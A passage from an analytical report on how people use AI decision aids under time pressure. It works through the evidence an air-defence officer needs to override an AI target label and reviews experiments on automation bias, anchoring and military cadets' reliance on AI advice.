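Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, use a related model in which evidence comes as separate cues of equal quality. There too, the average log odds grow in proportion to the number of cues. With s set to 1, the formula gives these times for a 94 percent label:

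| | Required odds | Time if v = 1 | Time if v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal costs** | 15.7 to 1 | 1.4 s | 34 s |
| **Wrongful attack ten times worse** | 1.57 to 1 | 0.2 s | 5.6 s |

An officer with good evidence can overturn the AI's label in a second or two, plus the time needed to take in the display and respond. An officer whose evidence is a fifth as good needs 25 times as long, which is more than the twenty seconds available if accepting a wrong label and overriding a correct one are equally serious errors. These times are averages, and by the average time the evidence would have reached the required level for only about 65 percent of wrong labels.

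The values of v are again illustrative, and a designer would have to measure them. The formula also suits a display that someone watches continuously better than a check that gives its result all at once. A 25-second radio call, for example, gives its result only at the end, so the relevant time is the full 25 seconds.

### When a check adds nothing or costs too much

A check has no value if no possible result would change the decision. Suppose 40 percent of airliners answer a radio challenge in time, and 5 percent of attackers answer by pretending to be airliners. An answer is then 8-to-1 evidence that the contact is harmless. If wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, overriding a 94 percent hostile label takes evidence of 15.7 to 1, so the officer would fire whether or not anyone answered, and the call would only use up time. If a wrongful attack is ten times worse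 than wrongly holding fire, an answer is more than enough to justify holding fire, and the call is worth making if there is time.

An officer can weigh the benefit of a check against the risk of losing the chance to act. Suppose the AI labels 100 contacts hostile with 94 percent confidence, and 94 are missiles and six are airliners. The officer either fires at once or watches the display for twenty seconds, with v at 0.2, and then applies the override rule. In the cost column, a missed missile counts as 1.

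| | Airliners shot down | Missiles missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal costs, fires at once** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Equal costs, checks first** | 4.4 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| **Airliner ten times worse, fires at once** | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| **Airliner ten times worse, checks first** | 1.6 | 11.9 | 27 |

These figures assume that the officer can still fire after twenty seconds. If the window closes during the check, no airliner is shot down, but all 94 missiles in every 100 contacts get through. If shooting down an airliner is as bad as letting a missile through, the check is worth making only when the chance of losing the window is below about 1 percent. If shooting down an airliner is ten times worse, the check is worth making up to a chance of about 49 percent. The same check can therefore be reckless or clearly justified, depending on how the two errors are weighed. The officer should not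 have to make that judgement alone in the moment.

Delay does less harm when there will be another chance to act, as when a second ship can still intercept a missile or a commander can strike a building tomorrow. Waiting is also more useful when new evidence is on its way, as it probably was for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

### What breaks the calculation

**Miscalibrated confidence.** The rule takes p from the software, and p may be wrong. Image classifiers commonly turn their internal scores into numbers that add up to 1, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains that nothing guarantees these numbers match how often the classifier is right. In its example, the numbers were too close to 0 and 1. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in images, reports that when conditions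 differ from those in training, confidence can be too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the kind of object.

If labels marked 94 percent are right only 80 percent of the time, the odds in their favour are 4 to 1 instead of 15.7 to 1. If wrongly attacking and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, an officer who relied on the displayed figure would demand almost four times as much evidence as necessary before overriding. If a wrongful attack is ten times worse than wrongly holding fire, the officer should hold fire unless other evidence supports the label. Correcting the software's confidence usually requires cases with known identities from the new conditions, and these may be scarce during a war.

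L should measure what the officer's evidence adds to the label. If software mislabels an airliner because its flight path resembles a missile's, an officer who studies the same path may make the same mistake. Amin and colleagues point out that an AI system that summarises an X-ray the expert has already studied may add almost nothing to the expert's judgement, however accurate the system is.

When an officer and a decision aid share evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the officer's and the aid's evidence each favour "hostile" by 10 to 1. If they share no evidence, the combined odds are 100 to 1. Kong and colleagues' formula gives about 22 to 1 if they share half their evidence and 10 to 1 if they share all of it. People who count the shared evidence twice can do worse with an aid than without one. In the same model, suppose a person already has 90 percent of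 the aid's cues but fully trusts it as an independent source. The pair then does better than both the person alone and the aid alone only when the aid's evidence is between 0.80 and 1.07 times as strong as the person's.

Measurements suggest that people and machines tend to fail on the same cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three human raters were right on 62.5 percent of items and an AI model on 65.3 percent. If the raters' errors had been independent of the model's, they would also have been right on about 62 percent of the items the model got wrong, but the published figures imply about 37 percent. Errors were more strongly correlated between two AI models (0.60) than between the raters and a model (0.41), so a second model would have been a less independent check than the raters were. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026)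 also found positively correlated errors in forecasting, and instructing the AI to reason differently from people did not reliably remove the correlation.

Wrong advice can also worsen a person's own perception. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that the 20 participants in an experiment were less sensitive when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. A designer should therefore test reviewers on cases the software gets wrong, with its advice showing, because their overall accuracy will probably overstate how many of its errors they can catch.

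**Deception.** An enemy can deliberately cause errors that the calculation treats as random. Suppose 95 percent of airliners and 2 percent of attackers send a civilian transponder code. The code is then 47.5-to-1 evidence that a contact is harmless, enough to override a 94 percent hostile label if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If the enemy learns this and has half of its attackers send the code, the ratio falls to 1.9 to 1. Past frequencies are least reliable for cues that are easy to imitate.

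Many people would refuse to say how many missed missiles are as bad as one destroyed airliner. They can still use the rule to find the value of k, the number of times worse a wrongful attack is than a missed missile, at which the decision changes. With a 94 percent label and 3-to-1 evidence against it, holding fire is better if k is more than 5.2. A commander may be able to say that it is without choosing an exact figure.

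Another approach is to limit one kind of error and then minimise the other, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion. Suppose a commander will accept attacks on no more than 5 percent of the harmless contacts that the software flags. An officer with a d' of 2 could meet that limit only by letting 36 percent of the flagged hostile contacts go. This approach avoids measuring the two harms on a common scale, but somebody still has to decide whether the limit is acceptable when it means letting that many hostile contacts go. Where the rules of engagement forbid firing without a particular form of identification, no value of k makes firing permissible.

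### How measured teams compare

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to the best combination of their own judgment and an aid's advice. In three experiments, just over 100 participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. They had no deadline and knew that the aid was right 93 percent of the time. They judged about 84 percent of images correctly alone and 90 percent with the aid. They would have reached 93 percent by accepting all the aid's advice, and about 95 percent by combining it ideally with their own judgment. Showing participants how strong the aid's evidence was made no measurable difference.

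The participants' sensitivity was closest to that of someone who defers to an aid as often as it is right, here 93 percent of the time, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. This strategy wastes good advice because a person should override the aid only when their own evidence is strong enough, not at a fixed rate. But the participants' responses after each kind of advice did not match this strategy, so they may have reached a similar sensitivity in another way.

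Other tasks show similar shortfalls. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier study of simulated ship collisions in which people followed an aid 71 percent of the time, although it was right 87 percent of the time. Ships passed more than twice as far apart when people followed the aid. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which an aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the aid alone. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) again found that people's performance was closest to that of the least efficient strategies it tested.

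People can lose the most from using advice imperfectly when the advice is most valuable. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared 127 people with an ideal user, who sets a different decision cutoff for each of the aid's two possible answers. The formulas for these cutoffs are in the supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. Participants fell furthest short of the ideal user when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

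Whether a person should stay in the decision depends on how good the particular aid is. Kong and colleagues reanalysed data on 315 people who answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI model's answer and could change their own. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, participants were right 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for the model alone. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, they scored 79.5 percent and the model 78.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, participants weighted the AI's information at about a quarter of the ideal level. A simulated rule that followed whichever answer was more likely to be right raised the GPT-4o result to 87.7 percent. With Llama, the rule did worse than the real participants, probably because they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

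Averages also hide differences between people. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants matched faces with an algorithm's help. On average they did worse than the algorithm alone, but 46.3 percent of them equalled or beat it.

A weaker human judge can still improve a stronger machine's decisions if a formula, rather than the person's intuition, combines their judgements. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* weighted each judgement by its confidence and found that human judgements improved results even on a task where language models outperformed human experts. To use this method on a warship, officers would have to record their own identification and confidence before seeing the machine's label, which would take some of the twenty seconds.

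## How advice and time pressure change what people choose

People who work with a decision aid usually perform worse than they would if they combined its advice with their own judgement in the best possible way. Two officers may accept the same wrong label from an aid for different reasons. One never looks at the altitude readout, while the other sees that the contact is climbing but gives the label more weight. Psychologists have tried to find out which stage of a decision advice affects, and whether a shorter deadline strengthens its effect.

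### Where advice can enter a decision

Suppose the software labels a contact hostile before the officer has looked at its track. The label could change the decision in several ways:

- The officer may look at less of the raw data because the label seems to make looking unnecessary.
- Accumulation may start closer to "hostile", so that less evidence from the display is enough to reach that answer.
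- The officer may anchor on the label, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards.
- The label may suppress the competing answer, so that evidence for "harmless" builds up more slowly.

Any of these can produce over-reliance when the label is wrong. An early experiment on automation bias, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gave some people an aid that was right on 88 percent of events. These people were 88.7 percent accurate, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the aid, while people without it were 83.7 percent accurate. The six events on which the aid erred were easy, since people without it got 97 percent of them right. Whether someone who followed the aid failed to look, or looked and discounted what they saw, cannot be determined from accuracy alone, but response times can help to distinguish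 the two.

### An accumulation model of advice

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues modelled how people use advice in simulated air traffic control. Their 24 participants were mostly young adults without professional experience. They watched pairs of aircraft fly towards a crossing point and judged whether the two would come dangerously close, which controllers call a conflict. Each participant had eight seconds per pair and made 2,400 decisions over two days. In half the trials, an aid displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside the aircraft, and it was right nine times out of ten. The researchers compared decisions made with each kind of advice to decisions about matched pairs of aircraft that participants judged without the aid.

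| | Accuracy | Mean time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 89% | 2.0 s |
| **Correct advice** | 94% | 2.1 s |
| **Wrong advice** | 73% | 2.5 s |

The people who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79).

The researchers explained these results with a linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which each possible answer has its own total of evidence and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. Each total starts at a random point between 0 and A and rises at a constant rate within a decision. The rate varies between decisions around an average, v. A total that starts at k and rises at rate r reaches its threshold, b, after (b − k)/r seconds, and the model adds non-decision time to get the response time.

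Advice can change the average rates:

rate for the advised answer = v(advised) + E

rate for the other answer = v(other) − I

Here v(advised) and v(other) are the rates without advice. E (excitation) is how much advice raises the rate for the answer it recommends, and I (inhibition) is how much it lowers the rate for the competing answer.

An example shows how to tell them apart. Suppose two aircraft will conflict. Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 3 units a second on average and evidence for "no conflict" at 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both totals start at zero and have a threshold of 6. The times below assume the average rates.

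| | "Conflict" reaches threshold | "No conflict" reaches threshold | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 8% |
| **Correct advice, inhibition of 0.5** | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | 2% |
| **Correct advice, excitation of 0.5** | 1.7 s | 3.0 s | 2% |
| **Wrong advice, inhibition of 0.5** | 2.4 s | 3.0 s | 24% |
| **Wrong advice, excitation of 0.5** | 2.0 s | 2.4 s | 24% |

Inhibition and excitation of the same size produce the same errors but different response times. With inhibition, correct advice doesn't speed up correct answers, and wrong advice slows them down. The participants showed this pattern.

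The fitted model contained both effects, but inhibition was much larger. The estimate for inhibition was 10 to 13 times its uncertainty, compared with two to three times for excitation. Advice barely changed the thresholds. The data did not support a version of the model in which advice gave the recommended answer an immediate head start. In this experiment, advice mainly changed how fast evidence for the competing answer built up.

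Inhibition gives some protection against blind acceptance. If someone took in nothing about the aircraft, inhibition alone could never produce an answer, because neither total would rise. Strong excitation could raise the advised answer's total to its threshold without any other evidence, and in the worked example an excitation of 3 would do so in two seconds. Differences between participants fitted this account. Those with stronger inhibition tended to gain more from correct advice, while those with stronger excitation tended to lose more from wrong advice.

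The protection takes time, since wrong advice delayed correct answers by almost half a second on a two-second decision. In the first session, participants took 2.6 seconds on average with the aid and 2.2 seconds without it. Strickland and colleagues warn that an imperfect aid may therefore be a poor choice where people have very little time. They add that their task needed no visual search, and that an aid that reliably directs attention to the right place would probably save time.

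With the aid, participants were right about 92 percent of the time overall, slightly more often than they or the aid would have been alone. But at the measured accuracies, they would have scored roughly a tenth more by ignoring it, because wrongly accepting advice lost them nine points. A correct answer earned one point, and wrongly rejecting advice lost one.

Wrongly accepting advice hurt participants' scores five times as much as wrongly rejecting it. Under the override rule, evidence of only 1.8 to 1 against a recommendation therefore justified rejecting it, even though recommendations were right 90 percent of the time. If participants' own evidence was normally distributed and independent of the aid, following this rule would have made them right on about 93 percent of pairs with correct advice and 84 percent with wrong advice. They were actually right on 94 and 73 percent, respectively.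 The experimenters had told them that accepting wrong advice would hurt their scores much more, but not how much more.

Excitation and inhibition are quantities in a model of people's answers and response times. The researchers did not record brain activity, so they did not observe one group of brain cells inhibiting another.

### More reliable aids and additional tasks

The aid in this experiment was about as accurate as the participants. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75 and 95 percent of the time on the same kind of task. People trusted the less reliable aid less, and it affected their choices and response times less. When people correctly rejected wrong advice, they again answered more slowly than without an aid.

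In their 2026 modelling guide, Strickland and colleagues conclude that people rely mostly on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. A label that is right 94 percent of the time may well be more accurate than the officer using it. A highly reliable aid could therefore weaken the protection that inhibition provides, because the officer starts to base the answer on the label itself. One warning sign in a test would be that correct advice makes people answer faster, as in the excitation rows of the table.

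The guide also changes how researchers estimate the model. The original analysis estimated a rate for each condition, then subtracted one rate from another to find excitation (E) and inhibition (I). The new version estimates E and I directly, so researchers can prevent either from taking an impossible negative value, or set both to zero and see how much worse the model fits.

The guide applies this version to an experiment in which participants sometimes had a second task, pressing a different key if an aircraft had a particular call sign. When such an aircraft appeared, the call sign slowed both ordinary answers by an amount P, so the model becomes:

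rate for the advised answer = v(advised) + E − P

rate for the other answer = v(other) − I − P

Removing the advice terms made the model fit much worse. When participants had the second task, the data were 547 times more likely with inhibition than without it. When they had only the conflict task, the evidence on inhibition was inconclusive. The evidence for excitation was weak in both conditions, but the data were about 15 times more likely if the second task reduced excitation than if the task had no effect on it.

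The second task seems to have made people less willing to let the advice trigger an answer, although people are often said to rely on automation more when they are busy. Strickland and colleagues consider this caution sensible, because a quick answer about the conflict could come before they noticed the call sign. The result might be different if the second task gave people no reason to wait.

### Starting closer to agreement

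Another accumulation study, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), did report that people start closer to the advised answer. In each of its two online experiments, 46 people saw X-rays with advice such as "AI: Fractured". They pressed one key to agree and another to disagree, and a message urged them to hurry if they took too long. The advice was right on 60 to 67 percent of trials. In the first experiment, participants agreed with 82 percent of correct advice and 26 percent of wrong advice.

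The researchers concluded that participants leaned towards agreeing with the advice before they had evaluated the X-ray. Their estimates only partly support this. In the first experiment, people needed 2.6 units of evidence to agree with human advice and 4.4 to disagree when the advice was wrong, compared with 3.5 and 3.7 when it was right. A lean that exists before someone examines the X-ray should not depend on whether the advice is right. In the second experiment, people needed less evidence to disagree than to agree when the advice was right, which is the opposite of the proposed lean. Strickland and colleagues avoided this problem by not letting thresholds depend on the correct answer, which a person does not yet know.

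The X-ray experiments also had no condition without advice, so they could not measure excitation or inhibition, but they could compare advisers. People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice from an AI than from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than from radiologists. In the model, this delay came from slightly higher thresholds for AI advice. Overall agreement hardly differed between advisers, so algorithm aversion appeared mainly as extra caution. A delay this short would make no practical difference to an officer with twenty seconds to decide.

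### Anchoring on an estimate

Anchoring is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. Researchers record a person's first estimate, show the advice and record the final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20, sees advice of 40 and settles on 30 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. That is sensible if the person and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people typically moved only about 30 percent of the way towards advice.

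In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts, most with more than fifteen years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown.

In their final estimates, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as moderate anchoring. But a weight of 0.44 is not in itself a mistake, since an expert should move almost halfway towards an adviser who is nearly as good. Better evidence of anchoring is that experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they gave it less weight then.

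The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. It was less helpful for judging whether an image contained more than 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for a genetic test. Experts changed 29 wrong answers to right ones in line with the AI, and 38 right answers to wrong ones.

Rosbach and colleagues count those 38 changes as automation bias, which gives a rate of 7 percent of the 560 aided judgements. Experts might have changed some of those answers after two weeks even without advice, but no group repeated the task unaided, so the number is unknown. But the 560 judgements also include many in which this kind of error could not have occurred, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate among the remaining cases must therefore be higher than 7 percent.

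Making an initial judgement immediately before seeing the advice does not prevent over-reliance either. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments with no time limit in which 348 people made a prediction and then saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70 percent of the time. People over-relied more when the models largely agreed, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform. An operator would not see such dissent on a military display that merges several analyses into one label.

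### Whether time pressure increases over-reliance

Even an ideal decision-maker would accept more wrong advice under a shorter deadline, because a label is available at once but evidence from the display takes time to build up. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding a 94 percent "hostile" label requires evidence against it of at least 15.7 to 1. In the drift diffusion model, with a drift rate (v) of 0.3 and noise (s) of 1, the evidence against a wrong label typically reaches about 37 to 1 after twenty seconds, but only 6 to 1 after ten. An ideal officer would therefore usually override the wrong label after twenty seconds and accept it after ten.

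A rise in over-reliance therefore does not prove that time pressure has made someone biased. It may not even mean that they give the advice more weight, because people who see the display less clearly also catch fewer wrong recommendations. The following figures come from signal detection theory and assume that the person's sensitivity, d', is 2, except in the third row, where hurrying reduces it to 1.

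| | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Unhurried** | 93% | 31% |
| **Hurried, gives the advice more weight** | 98% | 50% |
| **Hurried, sees the display less clearly** | 84% | 50% |
| **Hurried, ignores the advice** | 84% | 16% |

Over-reliance rises to the same level in the second and third rows. An experiment that reports only how many of the aid's errors people missed therefore cannot show whether they became more willing to follow the aid or worse at telling good advice from bad. Distinguishing the two requires measuring how people respond to correct advice as well.

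The pathology experiment gives the clearest evidence of greater reliance on AI under time pressure. The experts' average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it. In a separate analysis, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight they gave their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

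This increase in reliance may have been reasonable. The countdown raised the experts' unaided error from 13.55 to 15.29 percentage points, although this rise was only just statistically significant. If an AI is as accurate as an unhurried expert, and their errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight for its advice is 0.50. If hurrying worsens the expert's estimates by the measured amount and the AI's accuracy stays the same, the best weight rises to 0.56. The experts' reliance increased by about the same amount.

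Experts abandoned right answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 judgements in each condition. In these cases their average error was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But the errors varied widely, and with only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance.

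Two other civilian experiments used time limits closer to those in air defence. Salatino, Prével and colleagues, who tested cadets and officers as drone operators, describe both in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025).

In the luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey (2022), people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray, with or without an aid. Time pressure reduced performance both with and without the aid, which suggests that people saw less in the X-rays regardless of how they used the advice. People with the aid also agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. Salatino and colleagues treat these results as a sign that time pressure may increase over-reliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people rely on automation less when time is short. Neither description shows that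 time pressure made the screeners give the aid more weight.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people either 12 or 25 seconds to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants with 12 seconds detected fewer of the aid's errors and so over-relied on it more, which Salatino and colleagues describe as less accurate use of the automation. They could have missed the errors because they gave the advice more weight or because they compared the vehicles less thoroughly.

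Older results are just as mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people depended on automation more under time pressure. They also cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help, and those with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure did not significantly affect anchoring when consumers judged prices.

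Together, these experiments suggest that time pressure often makes people worse at catching wrong advice and sometimes increases the weight they give to advice. There is much less evidence that time pressure makes people give advice more weight than it deserves.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how hard the advice is to verify. In the air traffic task, participants could see everything they needed about both aircraft, and most answers took two or three of the available eight seconds, so a person could check the advice by doing the task. A pathologist cannot count every tumour cell in ten seconds, so the only quick check on the AI's estimate is another rough estimate. Choosing between uncrewed vehicles means comparing several options, and a person who runs out of time may have compared only some of them. Automation bias has often appeared when people were multitasking,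 but Rosbach and colleagues note that it also occurs when people do a single task, possibly because the automation's output is hard to verify.

How tight a time limit is depends on how long people need to check the advice. Nine seconds to check a suitcase may be more generous than twelve seconds to choose between vehicles. People may rely on the advice equally under an experiment's two time limits if both allow a full check, or if neither does.

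An aid's reliability affects how much a hurried person should rely on it, and apparently how much people do. Someone short of time has good reason to rely on an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, and less reason if it is right 75 percent of the time. But people can only respond to the reliability they have experienced or been told about. The pathologists' AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so knowing its average reliability would have helped them little in deciding whether to trust it on a particular image.

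Whether people see advice before or after forming their own judgement also matters. In the air traffic experiment, advice appeared together with the aircraft and could affect the decision from the start. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had already examined the case and committed to an answer, so the advice could change how they weighed the evidence but not how much of it they had looked at beforehand. The pathologists had also made an independent first judgement, but at least two weeks earlier. When they returned to an image, the AI's estimate was already there, so they did not have to form a fresh judgement before seeing it.

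An officer who must make a judgement before seeing the label, and takes twelve of the twenty seconds to do it, has eight left to read the label and resolve any disagreement. If that isn't enough, the officer must either keep the first answer or switch to the label without knowing why they differ. These experiments used such different tasks that comparing them cannot show how much of the variation in their results comes from the order of judgement and advice.

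The pathologists with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, tended to rely less on the AI, while those with more confidence in their aided estimates tended to rely on it more. Their average confidence also rose when they had the AI's help, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. Reviewers may therefore feel sure of a decision because the AI's recommendation matched their own, and a supervisor should not take that confidence as evidence of an independent check.

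Time pressure can also push people away from advice, as Rosbach and colleagues say it did in the luggage experiment. One reason may be that reading a recommendation and reconciling it with the display takes time. In the first session of the air traffic experiment, people answered more slowly with the aid than without it. Someone with a few seconds left may do better to look only at the display if they can judge it well, or if the aid is poor. But ignoring a good aid leads to more errors. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people working alone made more than twice as many errors as they would have made by accepting all the aid's advice.

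## What experiments with military personnel have found

The experiments on advice tested pathologists, students and volunteers, none of whom had to decide whether to open fire. Kahn and colleagues give reasons why military training could make people rely on software more than civilians do, or less. Officers who must act quickly may hand over more of the decision to software, particularly if they know their own limits better than the software's. But West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they have good reason to learn to use it well because their lives may one day depend on it.

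Researchers in the United States, Belgium, Israel and Australia have run relevant experiments. They measured different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

### Following wrong advice about an aircraft

Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey in return for a small course bonus. Half of those 236 finished it in less than 12 minutes.

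Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to say whether it was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings, wing tips and tail with a guide. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten rounds with limits of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After giving a first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested in these conditions or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it was right about half the time regardless of how the survey described the adviser.

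The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice. Excluding these rounds makes it easier to tell when following the advice was a mistake, but also removes the rounds most like the trust dilemma.

The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

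| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials analysed** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Switched to wrong advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Counted as rejecting correct advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the trials analysed include those in which the AI was right. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Even these figures include people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice. Among people who started with the right answer, the share who gave it up must have been higher still.

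The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39 percent of the public's, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. The 95 percent confidence interval was roughly 19 to 81 percent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft may be one reason for the difference. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this, because five rounds measure ability poorly. If everyone had guessed every time, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, close to the 25 in the public sample.

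Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have protected the cadets, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In the model, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against familiarity with AI as the explanation, but other parts of the cadets' training may still have helped.

The experiment also doesn't show what effect time pressure had, because the published results do not separate the seven-second rounds from the ten-second ones, and participants received no advice in the untimed practice rounds.

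### Why keeping an answer need not mean distrust

The paper describes the 44.4 and 45.1 percent as algorithm aversion and concludes that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This is hard to accept given the counts. The AI was right about half the time, so it gave correct advice in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. If cadets rejected it in 229 of them, their first answer must have been wrong in at least 89 percent of the 258. That is very unlikely for people who were choosing between two answers and got 77 percent right in practice. The same calculation for the public gives 90 percent.

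Most of these "rejections" were therefore probably cases in which the participant had already given the right answer, saw the AI give the same one and kept it. The paper does not report how often first answers were right in these rounds, so nobody can calculate the true rejection rate from the published totals. It could be much lower than 44 percent, and it could differ between cadets and the public.

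People who disagreed with correct advice may have kept their answer because they were confident in what they saw, rather than because they actively distrusted the system. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the two.

Comparing AI advice with human advice gives a better test of algorithm aversion. Cadets switched answers 6.5 percent of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no sign that participants held it against the adviser that it was a machine. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison is safer to rely on than the percentages themselves.)

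The cadets paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the survey described it as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public responded about equally to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is sensible. In this experiment, though, the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. The result shows that cadets respond to claims about testing, which helps them only if the claims are true in the conditions they face.

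When there are only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Anyone who could identify the aircraft fairly well would have done best to ignore it, although participants had no way of knowing this. The cadets therefore did well to keep their own answers in the experiment, but doing the same with software that is right 94% of the time could be a mistake.

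### Three years between the samples

The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, by which time AI chatbots had come into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the groups are still comparable because identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail requires no knowledge of technology, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They also say that the extra three years undoubtedly contributed to the cadets' higher scores for knowledge and experience of AI.

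Every cadet answered in 2025 and every member of the public in 2022, so no statistical adjustment can separate an effect of West Point from a change over time. If young people everywhere had become warier of AI advice by 2025, the result would look the same. The model also did not adjust for nationality, although the cadets attended an American academy and the public came from nine countries. A better comparison would test cadets and civilian students from the same country in the same month.

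The cadets' attitudes are consistent with greater caution but do not explain it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public, agreement led by 26.6 points. Yet the cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, so a reviewer can think well of AI in general and still doubt a particular recommendation.

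### Wrong advice in a drone simulation

At the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, Salatino and colleagues had cadets and officers act as drone operators in a simulation. More of them made the wrong decision when an AI recommended it.

To test whether a shorter time limit makes AI advice more persuasive, researchers need enough participants to detect a modest effect. An experiment in which 34 people each tried every condition would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation, but less than a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect half that size. Extra time helps people catch wrong advice only if they can use it to find evidence against the advice. Someone who has seen everything useful after three seconds may do no better with fifteen.

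### Responsibility and the sense of agency

Salatino and colleagues also found that participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI supported them.

Psychologists distinguish felt responsibility from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. An officer may know they pressed the firing key yet feel that the decision came from the software, so a fall in felt responsibility does not by itself show that people felt less in control of their actions. Researchers can measure the sense of agency by asking people how much control they felt, or by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result, which people tend to judge as shorter when they acted voluntarily. The two methods do not always agree.

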